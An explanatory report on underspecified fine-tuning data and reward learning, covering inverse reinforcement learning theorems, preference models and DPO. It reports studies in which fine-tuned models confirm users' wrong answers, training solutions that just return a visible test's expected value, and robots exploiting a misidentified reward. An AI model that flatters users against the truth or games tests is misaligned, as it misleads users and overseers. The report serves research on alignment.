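# Underspecified fine-tuning data: how models choose among objectives that fit the same examples

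## When training examples fit more than one objective

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but does not train it for a particular task. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the later stage as starting from the pretrained model, adding sources of supervision such as demonstrations, preferences and rewards, and producing a model that behaves better on the prompts it will receive in use. Every such source is finite, and a few thousand example conversations cannot cover what millions of users will type. The finished model therefore extrapolates on most inputs, and usually more than one extrapolation fits the examples. Training data is underspecified when two or more solutions fit it equally well but behave differently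 on other inputs. Developers therefore need to know how far they can still rely on fine-tuning to teach the objective they intended.

### What fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt x and a response y that someone has chosen as worth imitating. Developers adjust the model's weights to raise the probability of each y given its x, by maximising the sum of log π(y | x) over the dataset. Here π is the model's policy, a probability distribution over responses given a prompt, and the model answers by sampling from it (*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, 2025). The SFT formula doesn't specify a goal, so the model is trained to reproduce the responses without being given the reasons someone chose them.

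Preference fine-tuning starts from judgements of which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the policy to produce answers that score highly. A reward model is a learned reward function r(x, y), which gives a number to an answer or an outcome. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

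In this report, a model's "objective" is what its behaviour is aimed at, to the extent that this description predicts the behaviour. If we say a model has the objective "answer correctly", we predict that it will give correct answers on prompts nobody has tried, including prompts where a wrong answer would please the user more. The prediction can be wrong, and we make no claim about the model's inner life.

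### A dataset in which the user is always right

Suppose developers fine-tune an assistant on conversations in which a user proposes an answer and the assistant checks it. If every user in the data happens to be right, every reply is a confirmation, and both "answer correctly" and "agree with the user" fit all of the replies. Correctness and agreement are confounded features because they always occur together in the training data, so nobody could tell from the data which one matters.

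Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, built this dataset and trained a small open model from Google's Gemma family on it. In some conversations the user asked for a greatest common divisor (GCD), and in the others the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The fine-tuned model got better at finding GCDs and also at modulo operations, which the data never mentioned by name. It also confirmed wrong answers more often than before, about GCDs, other mathematics and, to a smaller degree, capital cities and medical questions. This is sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines, following earlier work, as aligning a response with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are illogical or false. Azarbal's team counted a wrong confirmation only if the model had given the right answer when asked plainly, so ignorance does not explain the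 result. However, their confidence intervals were wide, even for plain training on the GCD data, and one run's result does not reliably predict the next.

The real dataset is a little less clean than the idealised one. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) expanded it to 1,000 examples in *Inoculation Prompting* and printed one of them. The user writes only that they think the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The assistant calls the user's reasoning impeccable, although the user has shown none, and then correctly works through the steps to 32. Without the flattery, the dataset would match the idealised case, in which every reply is correct and agrees with the user.

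*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy. Honest agreement with a user who is right reads exactly like sycophancy, so reading the replies more closely would not help. A probe that has learned to detect only agreement mislabels the honest cases. To prevent this, 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples were genuine agreements.

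### Counting the rules that fit

A small case makes the size of the problem visible. Describe each question by four yes/no features: whether the user's proposed answer is right, whether the user sounds sure, whether the user claims expertise, and whether the question is about arithmetic. Four such features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of input. A rule assigns one of two replies, "confirm" or "correct the user", to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The training data covers the 8 kinds in which the user is right, and the reply to all 8 is "confirm". That fixes half of the rule and leaves 8 replies free. Exactly 2⁸ = 256 rules therefore fit the data without a single error. Four of them are:

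| Rule | User is right (in the data) | User is wrong (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | Confirm | Correct the user |
| Agree with the user | Confirm | Confirm |
| Defer to claimed experts | Confirm | Confirm for experts, correct the rest |
| Catch errors in arithmetic only | Confirm | Correct in arithmetic, confirm elsewhere |

More conversations of the same kind don't change this count. Ten thousand more users who are right would still fall into the same 8 kinds, and 256 rules would still fit. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of probability. Each example multiplies the odds between two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the observed reply. When both rules predict the same reply, that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however large the dataset grows.

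A distinguishing example is an input on which two solutions that both fit the training data give different answers. For example, if a user proposes that the GCD of 48 and 18 is 8, a model that answers correctly will say 6, while a model that agrees with the user will say 8. Used as a test question, the example shows which of the two rules a trained model follows on that input. Added to the training set with the correct reply, it becomes a contrast example, which shows one of two confounded features without the other.

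One contrast example eliminates half of the 256 rules, including "agree with the user". One of the remaining 128 corrects hesitant laypeople about arithmetic and agrees with everyone else. The data alone would determine the rule only if all 8 missing kinds of input appeared, and that number is small only because this case has few features. Twenty yes/no features give 1,048,576 kinds of input. A dataset with a million different kinds would still leave the replies to 48,576 kinds undetermined, so 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules would fit it.

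Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) define underspecification formally in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. A set of examples is underspecified for two rules h₁ and h₂ if the label y equals both h₁(x) and h₂(x) on every example. An input x separates the rules if h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). In their example, all the positive reviews in the data are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants, so the labels fit both a rule about sentiment and a rule about topic. A positive restaurant review would separate the two rules. Si and colleagues study in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed, but the same definition applies to fine-tuning.

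### What settles the choice

The count of 256 includes every lookup table that fits the data, but most of these are rules that no network is likely to learn. A learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well, narrows the choice further. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. Both give answers consistent with the evidence, but one offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking along the number line, while the other offers "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original. The paper also points out that a pretrained network can have quite different inductive biases from one that starts from scratch, which matters here because fine-tuning always starts from a pretrained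 model. Proposed sources of the bias include a preference for simple functions and expectations formed in pretraining.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* describes a well-known earlier version of this problem. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The mention of a date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that people project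 "green" onto new cases because they have done so many times before, which he called entrenchment.

That answer is less reassuring for the maths assistant than for emeralds, because "grue" is contrived, while "agree with the user" is a pattern language models already show. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), when users simply stated an incorrect belief, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Claims of expertise shifted the rate by at most 4.4% in any one model. Among the rules in the table, plain agreement therefore looks like a serious rival to correctness, and deference to experts much less so, at least for the models in that study.

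### Misspecification, overfitting and equivalent objectives

Data is misspecified, rather than underspecified, when the labels or rewards on the training inputs themselves are wrong by the designer's own standard. For example, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on Python problems whose solutions simply return the value that the visible test expects, although the developer wants a function that works in general. A model that fits this data perfectly has learned the wrong thing, and the fix is to replace the solutions. In the GCD data, every answer is right, so a model that fits perfectly may have learned what the developer wanted, and the fix is to add cases. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Wichers and colleagues call both datasets misspecified, although they took the GCD set from work whose title calls it underspecified.

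Overfitting is a third way for training to go wrong, and the usual test for it doesn't detect underspecification. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training examples and does badly on new examples from the same source, so developers hold some examples back and test the model on those. In the GCD case, the users in the held-back examples are also right, so a model that always agrees with them scores 100% on the questions where a user proposes an answer.

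*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation a + b = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and repeating it a thousand times rules none of them out, but adding a − b = 2 leaves only one. The differences between predictors show up under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from those seen in training, as happens when the assistant meets its first users who make mistakes.

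D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the test score and the intended solution. In one example of structural conflict, an image classifier for skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images. In an underspecified problem, the intended solution scores as well as any other, but nothing in the training procedure ensures that the model learns it. They argue that a structural conflict should produce the same defect in every training run, while underspecification lets runs that differ only in their random seed behave differently under stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. Divergent runs are therefore good evidence of underspecification, but agreement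 doesn't rule it out, because the runs may only share a strong inductive bias.

Two objectives can differ on paper and still yield the same policy everywhere. Doubling a reward function r(x, y) and adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best answer to each prompt unchanged. A policy that simply maximises reward would therefore act the same under either function, and no test of its behaviour could reveal which one it was maximising. Theorems about inferring rewards from demonstrations deal largely with this kind of ambiguity. It is harmless as long as the situations stay the same, but whether two objectives are equivalent depends on the range of inputs and actions under consideration. For example, "give correct replies" and "leave the user correctly informed" may recommend identical words in a chat window, then diverge once the assistant can also edit the user's notes.

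### The kinds of evidence and their reach

Researchers can prove which reward functions or policies fit a given body of data, often for an idealised learner with unlimited examples. Such a proof shows the most that anyone could infer from that data. Experiments are needed to find out which of the remaining candidates a particular network will adopt, unless the proof also models the training process.

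In a controlled experiment, the researcher deliberately confounds two features, trains a model, and then tests it on examples that distinguish them. Changing one part of the set-up at a time also shows what affects the result. The weakness of such experiments is how much of the case is arranged. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, reused the GCD set-up on open models with only about 20 training examples to create model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault for study. They dropped the runs in which the fault failed to appear. This suited their aim of studying how further training affects an existing fault, but it means that their results cannot be used to estimate how often such data produces sycophancy in the first place. The results also leave open whether artificially induced faults are good proxies for those in deployed models.

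Studying production models avoids the artificiality of purpose-built ones, but leaves too many possible causes for a behavior. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* surveys work that attributes sycophancy to RLHF. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that sycophancy can also spread through preference data on neutral subjects, depending on which teacher model generated the data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures, at successive stages of training, how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback. Such measurements can narrow down which stage introduces a habit, but outsiders seldom have access to the models from those stages or to the training data.

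Researchers also argue from first principles about which objectives training would favour in models more capable than any yet tested. Such arguments can show that an outcome is coherent and what it would depend on. Estimates of how likely the outcome is rest on assumptions about inductive bias, which experiments on current models can only partly test.

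## What proofs show about inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a reward function supplied by a designer, whereas IRL starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compute a reward this way, but the theorems about IRL show how much anyone could learn about a goal from demonstrations, even with an unlimited supply of them.

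The theorems treat the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and actions with fixed probabilities for which state follows each action in each state. The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number for each step from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a sequence of rewards is worth R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. Q(s, a) is the highest discounted total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and an optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. The observer also needs a planner, a model of how the agent gets from its reward to its behaviour. In the simplest planner, the agent always takes the best action.

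Ng and Russell found that a policy is optimal exactly when the reward satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires that following the policy has at least as much value as taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9. Every course of action then has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so all the inequalities hold with equality and any behavior is optimal. More observation can't rule this reward out because, as Amin and Singh explain, an indifferent agent may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a particular goal.

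Ng and Russell's remedy was a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. It favours those under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, with a penalty that keeps the reward at zero in most states. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the researcher, because the demonstrations fit a constant reward just as well.

### Potential shaping

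A constant reward is easy to recognise as useless. Other rewards that fit the same behaviour look like real goals. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a large family of them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, an agent might move from state A to B to C, with a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 10 at B and 0 elsewhere. The potential changes the reward for the step from A to B by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for the step from B to C by 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second change is discounted because it comes one step later, so the total changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the original rewards were 0 and 5, the new ones are 9 and −5, and both pairs have a discounted total of 4.5. Someone shown only the new rewards would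 think that the agent wanted to reach B and disliked going on to C, although the original rewards were only for reaching C.

The same cancellation happens on every path. The agent gains reward on entering a state and loses the same amount, after discounting, on leaving it, so the total return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. An agent that starts at B loses 10 whatever it does next. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

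Without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes that are certain to preserve the optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus (1975) with an earlier version of the shaping result.

### What optimal and error-prone agents reveal

When the environment is known and fixed, more changes to the reward cannot be detected from the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which ones for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming the observer has unlimited data. One such change, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to X or Y with equal chance, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same mean as rewards of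 2 and 0, so an agent that chooses by expected reward treats them alike.

How much an observer can learn also depends on whether the agent makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so it usually takes good actions but sometimes bad ones. A higher β makes it more reliable. With β = 1 and two actions worth 5 and 4, it takes the better one 73% of the time, and if they are worth 8 and 4, 98% of the time. An optimal agent would take the better action every time in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from its behaviour how much better that action is. Even with a Boltzmann-rational agent, an observer can't detect potential shaping, because the percentages depend only on the difference between the two values, which shaping doesn't change.

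| What the observer has | Changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Full policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Recorded behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent | The same, plus any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| Full policy of an optimal agent, including ties | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
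| Recorded behaviour of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states it visits |

The last row allows almost any reward in states the agent never visits, as long as that reward doesn't make a detour into them worthwhile.

Even the full policy of an optimal agent does not determine its reward. Suppose a driver always takes the first of three routes. Values of 10, 9 and 0 for the routes fit this behaviour, and so do values of 10, 0 and 9. If the first route closes, the second route is best under one set of values and the third is best under the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, unless the environment has just one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. This can matter even if no route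 closes, because a reinforcement learning algorithm may stop short of the optimum, and the policy it reaches then depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies.

### The same task and a changed one

Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity about the reward as harmless for a given use exactly when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. It is harmless for an observer who wants an optimal policy for the demonstrated task, because the infinitely many rewards that fit all have the same optimal policies. If the data come from a Boltzmann-rational agent, every reward that fits also ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

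The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. In the earlier example, where an action leads to X or Y, suppose the agent could instead take a certain reward of 0.5. The action is worth 1 under both (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the agent takes it. If the action always led to Y, it would still be worth 1 under (1, 1), but it would be worth nothing under (2, 0), and the agent should take the 0.5. The observer could not have predicted from the original demonstrations which option the agent would choose.

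A much smaller change can have the same effect. For example, the chance of Y might rise only from 50% to 51%, with rewards of 101 for X and −99 for Y. The mean reward in the original environment is again 1, so these rewards fit the demonstrations. In the new environment the mean is 0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99 = −1, so the agent should avoid the action. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change at all, then for any number, some reward function that fits the original data gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

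Changing the discount causes a similar problem. In the chain from A to B to C, shaping added +9 and then −10, which cancel at a discount of 0.9. At a discount of 0.5 they come to 9 − 5 = +4. If the true reward is −1 for the trip through B and 0 for staying at A, then under the shaped reward staying is better at the old discount and going is better at the new one. Skalse and Abate show that, whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include two that are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows once the discount or the transition probabilities change. The true reward is therefore at least half that distance from one of them.

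These results concern guarantees and don't show how often a real algorithm would pick such a bad candidate. Rewards of 101 and −99 for two outcomes of one action are strange, and a learner that avoided extreme rewards would never choose them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards can reduce ambiguity. But someone has to choose the restriction, and the demonstrations fit the excluded rewards as well as the remaining ones.

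The observer can also be wrong about the planner. Skalse and Abate find that if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. It will rank all policies correctly only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, though perhaps with a different β. An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal agent has no such margin for error. Neither observer can safely be wrong about the discount, yet most IRL methods assume a constant discount rate, and a large body of behavioural research suggests that people don't have one.

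### When the planner is unknown

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer who wants to know what a person values has to infer both the person's reward and the planner that turns it into behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write a person's policy π as p(R), the result of applying a planner p to a reward R, and assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. Even then, every reward R fits, because one possible planner ignores R and always outputs π.

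That planner looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. The surprising part of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. The paper mentions an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The sensible explanation is that people value the goods about the same whatever their number is, and that their planning has an anchoring bias. But three other explanations fit everything they do:

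- They value nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- They get a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and they always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They get a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and they always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes a thing. Suppose we have the shortest program that describes any planner and reward that fit π. A few more lines apply the planner to the reward, which gives π, and a few more turn π into any one of the three explanations above. Each of the three is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation. A similar argument applies to the sensible explanation and its mirror image, in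 which the person wants the exact opposite and always plans to get the opposite of what they want. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so an observer cannot use simplicity to determine even whether a person likes something or hates it.

This shows only that the bad explanations are about as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex, because it has to contain information that isn't in the policy. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why anchoring seems to affect chocolate more than wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person over time. Suppose the policy takes 9,000 bits to describe, the bad explanations 9,100 and the sensible one 10,000.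 A prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would favour each bad explanation over the sensible one by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

This second claim is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour. The first claim is proved, but the proof depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps in their argument take only short programs, which is reasonable for any ordinary language. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favour the sensible explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations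 above, but not mixtures that use different ones in different situations.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares rewards that fit the same behavior to physical theories that make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict what a person will do can use any of these rewards. The choice matters to someone who wants to help, because a helper who has the reward's sign wrong works against the person. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, show that whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which the helper's regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, is at least half the largest regret possible.

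### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct reply is to learn the planner separately. If researchers could watch people pursue known goals, they could learn how people plan and apply that where the goals are unknown. Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward in two steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them.

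Armstrong and Mindermann prefer normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Behaviour alone can't produce that agreement, so people must share assumptions of this kind, and an algorithm could use them too. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an algorithm would need only a few of these assumptions, and that enough data would settle what those leave open.

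Another option is to look inside the agent. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it calls when it estimates that its chance of winning is high or when it estimates that the chance is low. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

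Amin and Singh instead let the observer choose the environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may get a reward only from x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. A new layout serves the same purpose as a distinguishing example for a language model, since the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour in it.

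An observer who can design any environment needs very few of them. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, which halves the list of candidates for the best state in each round. The worst state is found in the same way. Then, for all the other states at once, the observer offers a choice between staying in that state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and the state in question 0.7. The agent turns down a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but accepts one with a 75% chance, so the value lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and each further gamble halves the range. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 for the gambles.

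Real observers have less freedom to choose mazes. In a test on 100-square mazes, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They tried to recover these rewards from a single maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and many settings of the older selection rule. Even the best combination of maze and setting was off by more than 5 on its worst square, on average. For observers who can choose only from a limited set of mazes, Amin and Singh propose picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

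These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Amin and Singh assume the agent plans optimally. They also let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out the kind of redistribution in the X and Y example. Armstrong and Mindermann assume nothing about how their agent plans, and they don't limit what the observer has seen. Their observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so watching it in another environment would add no information.

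### Language models trained by imitation

Given enough examples of a certain kind of prompt, a fine-tuned model that reproduces the demonstrators' answers will do about as well as they did on those prompts, whatever their goal was. This corresponds to the harmless case in IRL, where the task stays the same. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that when IRL is used for imitation, the inferred reward needn't match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation.

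Skalse and colleagues observe that when a new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. For a model that has seen only users who propose the correct greatest common divisor, a user who proposes a wrong one is such a state. Fine-tuning also leaves more undetermined than IRL does in several of the theorems, which assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and must infer only the reward, whereas fine-tuning data leaves part of the policy itself undetermined.

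Mistakes in the demonstrations raise the planner problem. Suppose the programmers who wrote the example answers often forgot to handle empty inputs. A model that gets similar requests can copy their habits without separating what they wanted from what they overlooked. If a user then asks for a much larger program than any in the data, the model may write working code or repeat the oversights, and the examples alone give no reason to expect one over the other. Pretraining may well help, because the pretraining text includes many discussions of which program behaviours are bugs. It could supply something like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but then the starting model, not the demonstrations, would distinguish the goal from the mistake.

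Inverse reinforcement learning applies more directly to a developer who wants to know what objective a finished model has, because the developer is then the observer and the model is the agent. The developer can easily test the model on thousands of specially designed prompts and can inspect its weights and activations. This is close to the situation Amin and Singh describe, but their guarantee holds only for an agent that plans optimally for a fixed reward, and a language model that makes mistakes doesn't meet that condition.

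## What preference comparisons leave undecided

Every comparison includes an answer that someone judged to be worse, which a set of demonstrations never does. Comparisons therefore rule out some rewards that demonstrations leave open, such as a reward that gives every answer the same score. To turn comparisons into a reward function, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ as

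P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers to a prompt have rewards of 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and raters choose the better answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 73%. Training a reward model adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the formula uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant C(x), which can differ for each prompt x, therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged.

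As with demonstrations, how often raters make mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are. Suppose a rater ranks a correct answer above a hedged one, and a hedged one above a confident mistake. Rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 2, 1.5 and 0. If a model is 50% sure of its answer, its expected reward for guessing is 1, so it should guess under the first set and hedge under the second. If raters never make mistakes, no number of comparisons settles which set is right. If they make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they will prefer the correct answer to the hedged one 82% of the time under the first set and 62% under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons therefore reveal more than perfect ones. Their result requires many judgements of each pair and mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, neither of which is guaranteed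 with real raters.

### Why DPO can ignore the constant

In RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the starting policy π₀. The best policy has a known formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(C(x)/β) for every answer, and it multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. The model chooses its answer but doesn't choose its prompt, so a bonus that comes with the prompt cannot affect what it does.

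Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training. Developers can use it in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons. For example, suppose β = 1 and two answers start at 50% each. If training moves them to 73% and 27%, their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the rewards of 3 and 2 did.

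The constant causes trouble when someone combines several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 100 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training with a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

A more serious gap is that comparing two answers doesn't determine how often the model gives answers that nobody compared. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start at 40%, and all other answers share the remaining 20%. A policy that moves to 58.5%, 21.5% and 20% has the same DPO loss on this pair as one that moves to 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%, because the preferred answer is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one in both. The second policy gives an answer that no rater has seen 90% of the time. Other training pairs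 and the starting model will usually make such an extreme outcome unlikely, but this comparison doesn't rule it out.

### Longer and more correct

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is correct and 100 words longer than the rejected one, which is wrong. Let the reward be *a* for a correct answer plus *b* for each 100 words. The preferred answer's reward is higher by *a* + *b* in every pair, so any two weights with a positive sum rank every pair correctly. All weights that add up to 2 also predict the same 88% preference for the correct answer.

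| Weights (correctness, length) | Training pairs | Correct answer against a wrong one 100 words longer | Correct answer against a wrong one 300 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

Only pairs in which the wrong answer is longer can separate these weightings. A few contrast examples with a 100-word gap would count against the last two rows. Weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 per 100 words would still rank those examples correctly, and would fail only when the wrong answer is more than 300 words longer. The contrast examples therefore need length gaps as large as those the trained model will be able to produce, because a model under training can keep adding words but can earn the points for correctness only once per answer. Under those weights, an extra 1,000 words earn 5 points,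 while correctness earns 1.5.

In real preference pairs, the length gap between the two answers varies, which helps distinguish "correct" from "longer" if raters make mistakes. Raters who care only about correctness will err as often when the gap is 50 words as when it is 300, and a reward model could learn from this to give length no weight. If the correct answer is always the longer one and raters always choose it, both objectives fit every pair, whatever the gaps are.

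### Reward models that pass the test and fail in use

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A known true reward determined which of two recorded movements was better, and the reward models learned from 52,326 such pairs. The models' inputs included everything the true reward depended on. Tien's team then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

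| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the distance between spoon and mouth shrank along with the signed difference between their positions, which turns negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to reward a low signed difference, so it gave its best scores to robots that moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. The learned reward scored these robots at 277 and the successful ones at 124, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failure.

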